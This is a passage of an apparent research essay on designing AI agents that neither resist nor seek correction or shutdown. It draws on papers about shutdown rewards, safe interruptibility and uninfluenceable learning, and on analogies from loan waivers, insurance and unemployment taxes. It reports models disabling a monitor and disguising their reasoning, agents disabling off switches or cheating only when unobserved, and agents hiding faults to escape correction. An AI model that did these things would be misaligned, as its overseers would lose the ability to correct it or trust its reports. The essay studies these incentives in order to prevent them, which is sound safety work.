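The fall from 73% to 1% mostly shows that the models followed an instruction, because the prompt for the transformed goal told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to do it. The drop in disguised reasoning is more informative, because the prompt did not forbid disguise and still mentioned that it could help. But only the other prompts told the models to avoid getting caught, which may account for some of the difference. Nearly all the disguise came from Kimi-K2.5, which attempted it 42% of the time when it could not disable the monitor. None of the prompts gave a model anything to gain from being stopped.

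### What could go wrong

The transformation discourages blocking only if blocking lowers the agent's score. If disabling requests took no extra time in the tile world, the agent would earn 12 whether it disabled them or went straight, and it might do either. If the disabling button lay on a shortcut that saved 0.1, the agent would press it and earn 12.1. Hudson therefore advises developers to build update channels so that disrupting them lowers the agent's score at least slightly. Carey found the same weakness in an agent that gained by avoiding the button, and utility indifference shares it. An action that improved the score would be just as attractive if it happened to provoke an update.

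Free refusal also has to be reliable. Suppose one refusal in ten fails. Going straight while refusing is then worth 9.5 under the normal goal, because the agent gets shut down 5% of the time. If disabling requests lowers the score by only 0.1, disabling them is worth 9.9, so the transformed agent does that instead. Hudson has suggested predicting the score as if the refusal will succeed, which would restore the intended ranking.

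The method depends on good predictions, which in practice would come from a critic, a second output of the agent's own neural network. In the table, if the critic overrated the disabling plan by more than 1, the agent would block requests. The critic must also learn what happens after a refusal, so developers have to leave some updates unapplied during training. When Hudson explained the method on an online forum, one commenter objected that developers would have to run an uncorrected agent for many steps, which seemed feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model with a good understanding of the world would need much less of this, and that training any very capable AI outside a simulation carries similar risks.

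The same commenter questioned the method's assumption that the agent follows causal decision theory, which considers only what its present choice will cause. Such an agent has already received its reward when it acts, so nothing that happens afterwards matters to it. An agent that instead reasoned that it was choosing for all its past and future selves at once could favour a policy of blocking updates, because earlier blocking would have helped it reach its present position. Hudson expects ordinary training to discourage this reasoning, and would train against it if necessary, but doubts that such training would be robust.

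The commenter also pointed out that trained models may not pursue their reward. Hudson agreed, but argued that models without goals have less reason to resist correction, and that the transformed reward would reinforce acceptance in either case. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a training signal, but the proofs apply only to agents that pursue the reward.

### Counting obedience or counting breaches

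Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five values, weighted in order of importance: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. In each round the agent can act, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. The top value scores these moves as

$$U_1 = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if it waits for approval} \\ -1 & \text{if it acts without approval} \\ -1 & \text{if it switches itself off} \end{cases}$$

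If the agent earned a point each time it obeyed an order to stop, it would gain by attracting such orders. Here it earns the point by waiting, whatever the human answers, so within a single round it is rewarded for its willingness to stop.

Over several rounds, though, the points add up. Nayebi multiplies the score in each successive round by a discount factor, $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an agent that waits in each of ten rounds collects about 6.5 points for deference. If a human shuts it down in the first round, it collects only 1, assuming rounds after a shutdown score nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid an order to stop, and none to attract one, because a shutdown ends its chances to earn points for deference.

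Counting only breaches would remove that reason. If waiting scored 0 and acting without approval scored −1, an obedient agent would get 0 whether or not it kept running. Designers would have to double the weight on deference to keep the same gap between waiting and acting. An agent that still expected to act without approval in 1% of rounds would lose an average of 0.01 a round while running and nothing after a human shut it down, so it would have a slight reason to prompt a shutdown.

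Nayebi's other values discourage the agent from protecting itself by lying or tampering with the switch. There is also a theorem that limits how often an agent with these values will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible over many rounds. But its conditions require an agent that cares very little about the future. Each of three safety margins must exceed

$$\frac{2 B_{max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

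where $B_{max}$ is the sum of the weights on the four safety values plus the largest possible task reward, also weighted. One of the margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. That is the lowest of the four safety weights, so it is less than a quarter of $B_{max}$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1/8, which means that $\gamma$ must be below 1/9.

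At that level, all future points for deference are worth less than an eighth of a point now, while acting without approval loses 2 points. The agent waits because it is almost as short-sighted as one with Hudson's one-step horizon, but its reward includes no prediction of long-term results to make up for this. Even that small amount could matter when the agent chooses between two honest proposals. It might offer the one less likely to get it shut down, even if the other would be more useful, because deference carries more weight than the task.

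### Wanting to be correctable

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose an AI with no separate task goal that could conflict with correction. Its overriding aim would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it, and it would do other work because they asked. Such an agent might seem likely to create faults so that people could correct them.

In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that an agent trained to like being shut down will either switch itself off immediately or act "really spooky" until humans shut it down. Harms would like an AI to search for its own flaws and report them, but warns against making it want to be changed, because it might then change itself. Harms thinks it should instead want people to be able to change it in good ways.

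The goal therefore depends on what people can do, not on how many repairs they make. An agent that adds a fault and lets somebody fix it has used up their time without making people better at fixing faults. If the goal counted repairs, the agent would benefit from continuing to break things. The goal can still make an agent a nuisance. In one of the stories Harms wrote to explain the idea, an AI follows its owner around while he tries to relax, because it wants his attention available for correcting it.

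Harms also tried to express people's power over an AI as a formula, which in simplified form is

$$\text{power} = E\big[\,v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\,\big]$$

Here $f(x, y)$ is what the AI delivers to a person who really wants $x$ but whose orders express a wish for $y$. For two sets of values, $v$ and $v'$, drawn at random, the formula is meant to measure how much better the outcome is, judged by $v$, when the person's orders express $v$ than when they express $v'$.

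The minus sign lets an AI raise its score by making the subtracted term lower. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and values the right drink at 1, the wrong drink at 0 and a flooded kitchen at −10. An AI that always serves what the person orders scores 0 when $v$ and $v'$ match and 1 when they differ, for an average of 0.5. A second AI serves the order only if it contradicts what the person really wants, and otherwise floods the kitchen. When $v$ and $v'$ match, both terms are −10, so the score is 0. When they differ, the score is 1 − (−10) = 11, so the average is 5.5. The second AI therefore scores higher, even though it would flood the kitchen nearly every time, because people nearly always order what they want.

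Harms has since withdrawn the formula but still considers corrigibility a better target than human values in general. Deleting the term with the minus sign would remove the reward for flooding the kitchen. But Harms worries that the AI might then respond to an unclear order by gathering power, on the assumption that most people would want it to. The proposal also lacks evidence from trained systems. According to the introduction to the interview with Wilbin, essentially nobody had tested it.

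## Triggers the agent cannot move

The designs so far let the agent influence its own correction but are meant to remove its reasons for doing so. Another approach is to tie correction to an event the agent cannot influence. In the formulas of Soares and colleagues, the reward gives an agent an incentive to cause a press only in proportion to $r$, the amount by which the agent can raise the chance of one. If nothing it does can change that chance, $r$ is zero and trying to cause a press only loses utility, however large the reward is. The agent also has no reason to try to prevent a press. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) lists triggers of this kind among the known ways to make an agent indifferent to correction, and governments and insurers use them too.

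### Help for those already behind

A look-back date, which the Countrywide settlement lacked, is a trigger the agent cannot move. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, used one when it announced on 14 April 2016 that some homeowners would have part of their debt forgiven. According to FHFA's *Principal Reduction Modification* (2016), they had to have been at least 90 days behind on their payments on 1 March, and about 33,000 borrowers were likely to qualify. In an example from FHFA's *FAQs*, a borrower who owes $200,000 on a home worth $150,000 has $27,500 forgiven. A homeowner who stopped paying in April 2016 in order to qualify would have damaged their credit record and still been ineligible.

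The programme still favoured people who had held out. Borrowers who had already accepted an earlier form of help could have part of their debt deferred but not forgiven. Anyone who noticed this would have had a reason to refuse the first offer in a future crisis. FHFA described the programme as a last chance, which would discourage waiting if borrowers believed it.

India's 2008 farm loan waiver suggests that even when borrowers cannot move the trigger for one rescue, they can still default in the hope of another. The government announced the waiver on 29 February 2008 for loans that had been in default on 31 December 2007, so nobody could qualify by defaulting in response to the announcement (Subramanian and Tantri, 2017). In the World Economic Forum's *The economic effects of India’s farm loan bailout* (2015), Xavier Giné and Martin Kanz report that it cancelled all or part of the debts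 of up to 60 million rural households, at a cost of $16–17 billion. Afterwards, borrowers in the districts with the largest write-offs began to default in large numbers. The waiver had just cleared the bad loans in those districts, so Giné and Kanz conclude that good borrowers were now defaulting, perhaps because they expected another rescue. Their full paper, *The Economic Effects of a Borrower Bailout* (2018), adds that defaults came to follow the electoral cycle more closely. Borrowers had reason to hope for another waiver, since Uttar Pradesh announced its own right after the national one, and the party that won the state's 2017 election had promised another, according to IGC's *Hazards of farm loan waivers*.

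Farmers may also have defaulted because they doubted that banks would lend to them again, which gave them less reason to repay. In districts that received more than the median amount of debt relief, banks made only 36 cents of new loans for every dollar written off, compared with $4 in the other districts. In a survey by Indarte and Kanz, people who had not received debt relief said that such policies make future relief more likely, while people who had received it said the opposite.

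Even a modest chance of another waiver can make defaulting worthwhile. Suppose a waiver is worth 20 to a borrower and defaulting costs 5. After the look-back date, a borrower who expects no further waiver would lose 5 by defaulting. But if the borrower sees a 30% chance of a second waiver with a later look-back date, the expected gain from defaulting is 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1. Defaulting is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 25%.

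A look-back date may not work even once for an AI system in training. A homeowner who defaulted before the announcement did so for other reasons, and the later payment cannot change that. But training reinforces accidental faults too, so developers who reward old faults during training teach the model to produce more of them, even if the reward was unexpected.

### Paying on the weather

Ordinary crop insurance pays when a farmer's own harvest fails, so the farmer may take less care of it. Index insurance pays according to an outside measurement, such as the rainfall at a weather station or the average yield of a district. A farmer who neglects the crop loses the harvest and gets no extra money. But the measurement may not match what happens on a particular farm, a problem insurers call basis risk. For example, if the insurance is based on rainfall and pests destroy a harvest in a year of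 good rain, the farmer gets nothing.

Suppose drought comes in 20% of years and ruins the crop in four droughts out of five, while pests ruin it in 10% of the other years. The crop then fails in 24% of years, 16% from drought and 8% from pests. A rainfall policy pays nothing after the pest failures, which are a third of the total. It also pays in the 4% of years when the crop survives a drought.

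An insurer can combine the two kinds of policy. Suppose the full payment is 60, but prices have fallen since the farmer bought the policy, so a healthy crop is now worth only 45 more than a ruined one. The insurer pays part of the 60 if the crop fails and the rest if there is a drought.

| Share of the 60 that depends on the farmer's crop | Gain from ruining the crop | Payment after pests | Payment after a drought the crop survives |
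|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 45 | 15 |
| 50% | −15 | 30 | 30 |
| 0% | −45 | 0 | 60 |

Any share below 75% removes the reason to ruin the crop, so the insurer does not need to rely on rainfall alone. But the lower the share, the less help the farmer gets after pests. If prices fell so far that a healthy crop was worth only 20 more, the share would have to be below a third.

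Farmers cannot stop the rain, but someone could cover the rain gauge to lower its reading. An AI system might find it much easier to reach the instruments used to trigger its correction. Averages are also less secure as triggers with AI. One smallholder barely affects a district's average yield, and one copy of a model would barely affect the average fault rate of a thousand copies, but copies that behave alike may shift that average together.

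### Reading the incentive from a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general test for whether an agent could gain by controlling something. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the agent's decision and its payoff. They prove that an agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the payoff. If such a chain exists, some choice of probabilities and payoffs will produce the incentive.

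One example is a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user's opinions more extreme. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The posts would still affect the user's opinions, but the system would gain nothing from changing them.

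With a shutdown button, the agent's decision affects whether the button is pressed, and the press affects the payoff. Hudson's transformation removes the second link, because the agent receives its reward before a press can affect it. A trigger that the agent cannot influence removes the first link, which gives more protection. If only the second link is removed, the agent can still disable the button by accident, or because the button lies on a shortcut. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) points out that if no causal path leads from a decision to an outcome, the agent cannot cause that outcome, intentionally or otherwise.

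A diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Utility indifference balances the payoffs so that they cancel, but it keeps both arrows, so its diagram looks just like that of the original picture-making agent. The designers also have to know all the arrows, and the diagram will be missing one if a capable agent discovers a new way to influence the people who press the button.

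### Learning that the agent cannot steer

For an agent that learns its goal from people, the trigger is whatever settles the goal, such as a parent's answer to the child choosing a career. Armstrong and colleagues call a process unriggable if it is not riggable in the sense described earlier, and write the condition as

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

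A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, $h$ is a complete record of what the agent did and observed, and $e(h)$ is the average of the goals that the process might assign after that record. The same must hold from any point partway through. The child's case fails this test if the mother is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor. It passes if each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, because the child then has a 50% chance of hearing banker whichever parent they ask.

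An agent can still manipulate the process when the average is fixed. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning. The agent that built an arm to press its button after tails did something similar when it chose which situations would end in a press.

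Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. They illustrate this with a reward written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can influence its goal by writing the message itself. It loses that influence if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on.

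The last version can make any learning process uninfluenceable by setting the goal to whatever the agent would have learned had it followed a fixed default policy. Causal indifference works similarly. In the grid experiment, the default was to ask the mother. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, an ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and expected to score 5.2. It scored only 2.45 on average when judged by the mother's answer. The agent with the fixed default walked the extra distance to the mother and scored 5.0.

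The drawback of this protection is that a message people would have written if the agent had never run cannot mention anything the agent has done. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an uninfluenceable process requires designers to decide a lot in advance. They leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process could be easier to change.

### Interruptions that the agent does not learn from

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), let people press the button whenever they like and try to keep the presses from affecting what the agent learns. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns it nothing. Going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though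 its owners would rather it went out.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. The Q-learning algorithm values a move by the best action that could follow it. The best action outside is to pick up a box, so Q-learning values going outside at 1, however often people step in. The Sarsa algorithm uses the action that actually followed. Half the time that was a forced stop, so Sarsa values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. A small change corrects this by making Sarsa use the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

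The aim is an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. If its owners gave a Q-learning robot a reward of 2 for standing still, it would stand still. It would have no reason to misbehave in order to be stopped, because its value estimates do not account for being stopped.

Too many interruptions can keep an agent from exploring enough to learn its task. In the proofs, presses therefore sometimes fail, but less often over time. Orseau and Armstrong show that a failure rate of 1/log t at step t is sufficient. At that rate, about one press in seven would fail at step 1,000, and one in fourteen at step 1,000,000.

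Another drawback is that an agent that ignores interference with its actions also ignores the damage it does to itself. Langlois and Everitt (2021) found this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, where they trained agents on two grids. On the first, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. On the second, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which favour the policies that score best, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

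Hudson objects that the method works only because it leaves the agent's own policy and the human's signal out of the agent's model of the world. A more capable agent would presumably work out that it has an off switch and that people use it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent, able to learn any computable deterministic environment, can be safely interruptible, so intelligence alone does not make the method fail. But that agent still plans as if nobody will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong also do not know whether the method extends to algorithms that adjust the policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language models.

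### When correction has to depend on conduct

All these designs face the same difficulty. People correct an agent because of what it has done, and a trigger that ignores the agent's conduct will stop a sound agent as often as a faulty one. Developers therefore want misbehaviour to make correction much more likely, but the more it does, the more easily the agent can get itself corrected.

The table shows the trade for the main worked example. Carrying on is worth 100, misbehaving loses the agent 2 if no correction follows, and an agent that behaves well has a 10% chance of being corrected.

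| Chance of correction after misbehaviour | Largest reward that does not induce it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100.25 |
| 50% | 102.50 |
| 20% | 116 |
| 11% | 278 |
| 10% | no limit |

Random audits are triggers the agent can only partly influence. Suppose the developers of the picture-making agent look at only one batch in ten, chosen at random. Disturbing pictures then lead to a press 9% of the time instead of 90%, and good ones 0.2% of the time instead of 2%. With the original reward of 12, good pictures are worth 10.004 and disturbing ones only 0.09 × 12 = 1.08. The agent would do better by drawing disturbing pictures only if the reward exceeded about 113, compared with 11.14 when the developers looked at every batch.

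Audits can still catch a lasting fault. If a fault makes every batch disturbing, the developers have an 85% chance of stopping the agent within 20 batches. An agent that wanted to be stopped would have to spoil about eleven batches on average, giving up 10 each time, to collect 12 once. But an agent with a real fault also produces about eleven bad batches before anybody stops it. That may be acceptable with pictures, but Hudson notes that even an agent that accepts every update can do significant damage before people have a chance to request one. Rare audits give it more time to do that damage, and they don't help against an act that does irreversible harm the first time.

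Rarer audits also discourage deliberate errors only by multiplying what the agent loses to get corrected. If a coding agent can break a test and restore it without losing anything, it has an incentive to do so whenever the reward for accepting correction is worth more than carrying on, however rare the audits are.

The lottery works only if the agent cannot tell when it has been chosen. If the picture-making agent could recognise an audit, it would draw good pictures until one came and then a disturbing batch, which would again be worth 10.8. Langlois and Everitt observed an agent behaving selectively in this way to avoid being stopped. Their supervisor simulated an agent's policy and stopped the real task if the agent cheated in the simulation. An agent trained with evolution strategies learned to work honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task. A Q-learning agent cheated in both,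 and the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning result because it shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

Developers could also reward the agent whenever the lottery selects its work, whatever the audit finds, so that the agent could not increase the reward by spoiling the work. But an agent that loses by being corrected would still have a reason to avoid correction, as it would with a bonus for willingness, and here it could do so by hiding its faults. Compensating the agent for that loss would require a reward that depends on the audit's finding, which the agent can influence.

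A fixed timetable avoids this problem. If developers replaced every system at the end of each month, faulty or not, no system could change its replacement date through the quality of its work. Developers could then compensate it by any amount without giving it a reason to need replacing. No fault would last longer than a month, though an urgent one would still need another trigger. Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions as an open problem. An agent that will be stopped at two every morning should leave its work in good order beforehand, but one trained to act as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to.

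## Making the one who fails bear part of the cost

When help or correction cannot be given on a fixed schedule and has to depend on a failure, insurers and governments often leave whoever failed to bear part of the loss.

Suppose help is worth 30 to somebody who has failed, and failing costs 10 in itself. A person who fails on purpose then gains 20. If the helper charges for the help, any charge above 20 removes that gain. But above 30, even someone who failed by accident does better to refuse the help. Write $h$ for the value of the help, $k$ for the cost of failing and $c$ for the charge. The charge works when

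$$h - k < c < h$$

This range is exactly as wide as the cost of failing. If failing costs only 0.5, the charge must be between 29.5 and 30. If failing costs nothing, any charge large enough to remove the gain also makes the help not worth having.

People also value help differently. Suppose one borrower values it at 30 and another at 45, and failing costs each of them 10. The charge must be between 20 and 30 for the first and between 35 and 45 for the second, so no single charge suits both.

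A fine for failing can still have an upper limit, even if people owe it whether or not they take the help. Refusing the help no longer saves them any money, but they can avoid the fine by hiding the failure. Somebody who can hide it for free gives up help worth 30, so they come out ahead by hiding it once the fine exceeds 30.

### Charging employers for layoffs

In the United States, payroll taxes on employers fund unemployment benefits, and in almost every state an employer's tax rate rises when its former workers claim benefits. This is called experience rating. Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth (2026), in *Employer Contestations and Access to Unemployment Insurance*, note that no other country finances unemployment insurance this way. The system's designers wanted to discourage layoffs and to give employers a reason to check that only eligible workers claimed.

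The charge often covers only part of the cost. Suppose a laid-off worker draws $2,000 in benefits and the employer's later taxes rise by $800. Other employers pay the remaining $1,200, in effect subsidizing the layoff. An employer that already pays the maximum rate gets a larger subsidy, because its next layoff adds nothing to its tax.

Feldstein (1975) argued that this matters most for temporary layoffs, in which a firm sends workers home during a slack period and later calls them back. Poor experience rating and the exemption of benefits from income tax together implied a very large subsidy to such layoffs, though Feldstein noted that nobody had yet done a careful statistical test. *Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer* (Duggan, Guo and Johnston, 2022) reports that by 1978 Feldstein was attributing half of all temporary-layoff unemployment to the subsidy.

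Later estimates were lower. Topel's estimates in *On layoffs and unemployment insurance* (1983) imply that moving from no experience rating to full rating would cut the flow of workers into unemployment by about 20%. *The Effects of Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Benefits on Layoffs* attributes just over 20% of temporary layoffs to incomplete rating. Much of the early work compared states with stronger and weaker rating, which makes it hard to identify the cause of the layoffs. States with many seasonal businesses might have chosen weak rating because those businesses wanted it, in which case the layoffs would explain the tax rules as much as the rules explain the layoffs.

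Washington State offers a cleaner test. From 1972 to 1984, all its employers paid the same tax rate. A federal law then required every state to have a top rate of at least 5.4%. Charging every employer that much would have raised far too much money, so Washington introduced experience rating in 1985. By 1989 its rates ran from 0.6% to 5.42%. Anderson and Meyer (2000), as summarised by Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth, compared the change in Washington with the change in other states over the same years. Experience rating lowered the rate of benefit claims by 10% to 18%. It also reduced the seasonal swing in claims by 16% to 31%, as we would expect if firms had become more reluctant to lay people off in quiet months. These estimates are imprecise because only one state changed its system.

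In a broader study, Duggan and colleagues used the states' tax schedules to calculate how much a layoff would raise a firm's taxes. They then tested whether firms facing a fall in demand adjusted less where this penalty was higher. The average penalty, $100 per worker for a 10% layoff according to an early draft, reduced firms' adjustment by 11%, so firms still made nearly nine tenths of the adjustment they would have made without it. By the researchers' estimate, experience rating prevented 852,000 layoffs in 2008.

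Firms can also respond by moving the risk. *Hiring Under Separation Risk* (2026) matched job advertisements from 2010 to 2024 with state tax rules. When a state's charges rose by one standard deviation, a typical firm operating in several states advertised about five fewer jobs there in a year, but there was little sign that it advertised fewer overall. An AI agent might do something similar if its developers penalized it for faults in one kind of work but not another, for instance by passing its riskiest tasks to a helper whose faults nobody counts.

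### Deductibles and waiting periods

With a deductible, the insured person pays the first part of every loss, such as the first $500 of any repair. With a waiting period, the insured person bears the losses from an initial stretch of time. Under the long-term disability policies that many American employers buy for their staff, payments begin only after a worker has been unable to work for a set period, such as 90 or 180 days.

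*Moral Hazard and Claims Deterrence in Private Disability Insurance* (Autor, Duggan and Gruber, 2014) studied nearly 10,000 of these policies, covering about a million workers between 2000 and 2006. It looked at what happened within a firm when its policy changed, so lasting differences between firms could not distort the result. Doubling the wait from 90 to 180 days might halve the likelihood of a claim, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Researchers measure disability plan elimination period effects* (2012), a trade-press report on an earlier version of the paper.

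Most of that fall has nothing to do with incentives. Autor and colleagues attribute about 60% of it to claims that would have ended before the longer wait was over. So of every 100 claims under the shorter wait, about 30 would disappear because the worker had already recovered. About 20 more would disappear because people who could have qualified under the longer wait did not claim.

Low earners, who presumably have less in savings, responded no more strongly than high earners. Autor and colleagues take this as a sign of moral hazard, rather than of people being unable to afford six months without pay. The response also came mainly from the healthiest claimants, who would have gone back to work after a spell on benefits. A long wait probably discourages them most because, unlike people who cannot work, they give up months of wages to qualify.

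A waiting period could have the same effect on the agent that works slowly to get more computing power, an upgrade worth 30 to it. If working slowly loses the agent 2 per batch, and its developers upgrade it only after 20 slow batches, it would have to give up 40 to gain 30. An agent that is slow because it lacks computing power gives up nothing, since it could not have worked faster. But the developers have to accept 20 slow batches before they help it, which rules out this method for any fault that could do serious harm in the meantime.

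### Precautions as a condition of payment

A helper can also refuse to pay anyone who took no precautions. When highly pathogenic avian influenza, a severe form of bird flu, reaches an American poultry farm, the owner has to destroy the flock. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, pays the owner the birds' market value. At the start of the 2014–15 outbreak, it paid in full whether or not the farm had a plan for keeping the virus out. From 2016, larger farms had to declare that they had such a plan and were following it to be paid. A 2018 rule added an audit of the paperwork at least once every two years.

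APHIS concluded that this was not enough and gives its reasons in the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024). By November 2024, the outbreak that began in 2022 had cost more than $1.4 billion. The virus had infected 67 commercial farms at least twice, 19 of them at least three times, and farms with repeat infections had received about $227 million for their birds. The department's announcement, as reported in The Poultry Site's *APHIS announces updates to HPAI indemnity program* (2024), gives a figure of over $365 million, out of nearly $1.1 billion paid to more than 1,200 producers. On either figure, about one producer in twenty received at least a sixth of the money. This could be partly because these farms were large or stood near wetlands, where wild birds carry the virus.

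APHIS was concerned about moral hazard. A farmer who expects payment after every infection has less reason to keep wild birds away from the feed, even if he would never infect his flock deliberately. Under the rule that took effect on 31 December 2024, a farm that has had the virus must pass an inspection before it restocks, or it will receive nothing if the new birds catch the virus in the same outbreak. The inspection is normally in person, followed by a virtual one every six months until the state is free of the disease. Farms a few kilometres from an infected one must pass an audit, usually by phone camera, before they bring in new birds. Smaller farms are exempt.

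The in-person visits are meant to fix a flaw in the paper audits, which showed whether a farm had a good plan but not whether anyone followed it. An inspector can find signs of rats near the bedding, or hear a draught from a hole in the wall that a camera would miss.

In the data APHIS reviewed, no previously infected farm that had volunteered for an audit was reinfected within 180 days of the audit and restocking. Farmers who volunteer are probably more careful to begin with, so the audits may explain only part of this result. APHIS later reopened the rule for public comment.

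Unlike a charge, such a condition does not penalise bad luck. A careful farmer whose flock falls ill still gets its full value. But paying in full also does less to prevent deliberate failure. In the opening example, if the helper pays the full 30 to anyone who took precautions, a person can pass the inspection, fail on purpose and gain 20. Developers who rewarded an agent for accepting correction only if it had run all its tests would face the same problem, because the agent could run the tests and then introduce a fault they did not cover. If the only proof of testing were a log that the agent wrote itself, the developers would be relying on the kind of paper audit that APHIS found inadequate.

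### Fewer failures or fewer claims

Experience rating charges employers for benefit claims, not for layoffs as such. An employer can therefore lower its tax by keeping its workers or by preventing those it lets go from collecting benefits. *Employers and Unemployment Insurance Take-Up* (Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury, 2025) measures how much employers in Washington influence claims. Its appendix shows that differences in how often former workers claim affect employers' tax ratings as much as differences in how many workers leave.

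Anderson and Meyer had already found signs of this. After Washington introduced experience rating, the share of claims that the state denied because of how the worker had left the job rose by between 51% and 66%. Employers have a lot of influence over these decisions, since they can argue that the worker quit or deserved to be fired. Denials on other grounds, such as failing to look for work, fell by between 9% and 17%, so the state had not simply become stricter. Before the change, it had received about 42,000 claims a month and denied about 5% of them because of how the job ended. A 50% increase would mean some 12,600 more denials a year. Some of those workers had presumably quit and were not entitled to benefits, and experience rating was partly meant to catch them.

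Other evidence suggests that employers also contest valid claims. Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth surveyed 1,508 people across the country who had been unemployed between 2019 and 2024. Of the 526 who had applied for benefits, 26% said their employer had contested the claim, and 36% of those received benefits anyway. The share of contested claims that were valid may be higher than 36%, because some eligible workers give up when their employer objects. It could also be lower, since the survey could not check eligibility and some people may have received benefits they were not entitled to.

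In 2020, when states stopped charging employers for claims caused by the pandemic, the share of contested claims was 11 percentage points lower than in the other years. That fits the idea that employers contest claims to save tax. But 2020 was also a year of mass layoffs, and it is hard for an employer to argue that workers quit when it laid off hundreds at once. Matching workers to their employers' tax rates would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth could not do this.

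The survey's 26% is far above the 4% of claims that Lachowska and colleagues found employers formally contesting in Washington. Washington is unusually generous to claimants, and people in the survey may have counted a manager telling them not to bother applying, which leaves no official record. Lachowska and colleagues also find that employers who appeal more often have fewer former workers who claim, which suggests that appeals discourage people from claiming. They conclude that the system's main error is that eligible workers do not claim. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that opposes experience rating, adds that firms can avoid the charge altogether by hiring contractors instead of employees.

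Some of the fall in claims in Washington may therefore reflect workers who lost their jobs and did not apply. This problem affects the estimate by Duggan and colleagues less, because it measures how firms adjusted to a fall in demand rather than how many people claimed.

An agent that loses by being corrected has the same choice as these employers. Suppose it finds a fault in its work that is certain to be corrected unless it repairs or hides the fault. Correction would lose it 5, repair 3 and hiding 1, so it hides the fault. Making correction ten times as unpleasant would not help, because hiding would still lose it less than repair. The developers would have to make hiding difficult enough to lose the agent more than 3, or be more lenient about faults it reports. Alternatively, they could cut the loss from correction to less than 1, and the agent would then let them correct it rather than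 repair or hide the fault.

### Setting the shutdown reward slightly low

Developers can make an agent bear part of the loss from its own shutdown by setting the shutdown reward a little below the value of carrying on. In the main worked example, where carrying on is worth 100, a reward of 95 leaves the agent 5 worse off after a button press, so it has no reason to cause one. It has some reason to prevent one, since removing the 10% risk would raise its expected payoff by 0.5. But prevention would lower that payoff by 2, so the agent leaves the button alone.

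The gap of 5 gives the developers some room for error if they have misjudged the value of carrying on, or if that value changes. The table uses the thresholds of Soares and colleagues to show how far that value can move before the agent interferes.

| Reward for shutting down | Safe values of carrying on, if manipulation costs 2 | Safe values of carrying on, if manipulation costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
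| 100 | 99.75 to 120 | 99.99 to 101 |
| 95 | 94.75 to 115 | 94.99 to 96 |
| 90 | 89.75 to 110 | 89.99 to 91 |

The agent causes a press below each range and prevents one above it. If manipulation lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and the developers expect carrying on to be worth about 100, then with a reward of 90 their estimate can be off by about 10 in either direction.

The same discount is a mistake for an agent that loses 0.1 by manipulating. With a reward of 95, preventing the press is worth 99.9 and ordinary behaviour 99.5, so the agent prevents the press. As with the charge in the opening example, the less the agent loses by failing, the narrower the workable range.

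Developers might try to widen the range by penalising the agent for deliberate faults. In the main example, where misbehaving raises the chance of a press to 90%, suppose they deduct 10 after a press whenever the agent caused the fault on purpose. The largest safe reward then rises from 100.25 to 111.5. If they recognise only one deliberate fault in ten, it rises to 101.4. If they cannot tell deliberate faults from accidents and deduct 10 after every press, the deduction only makes the reward 10 smaller.

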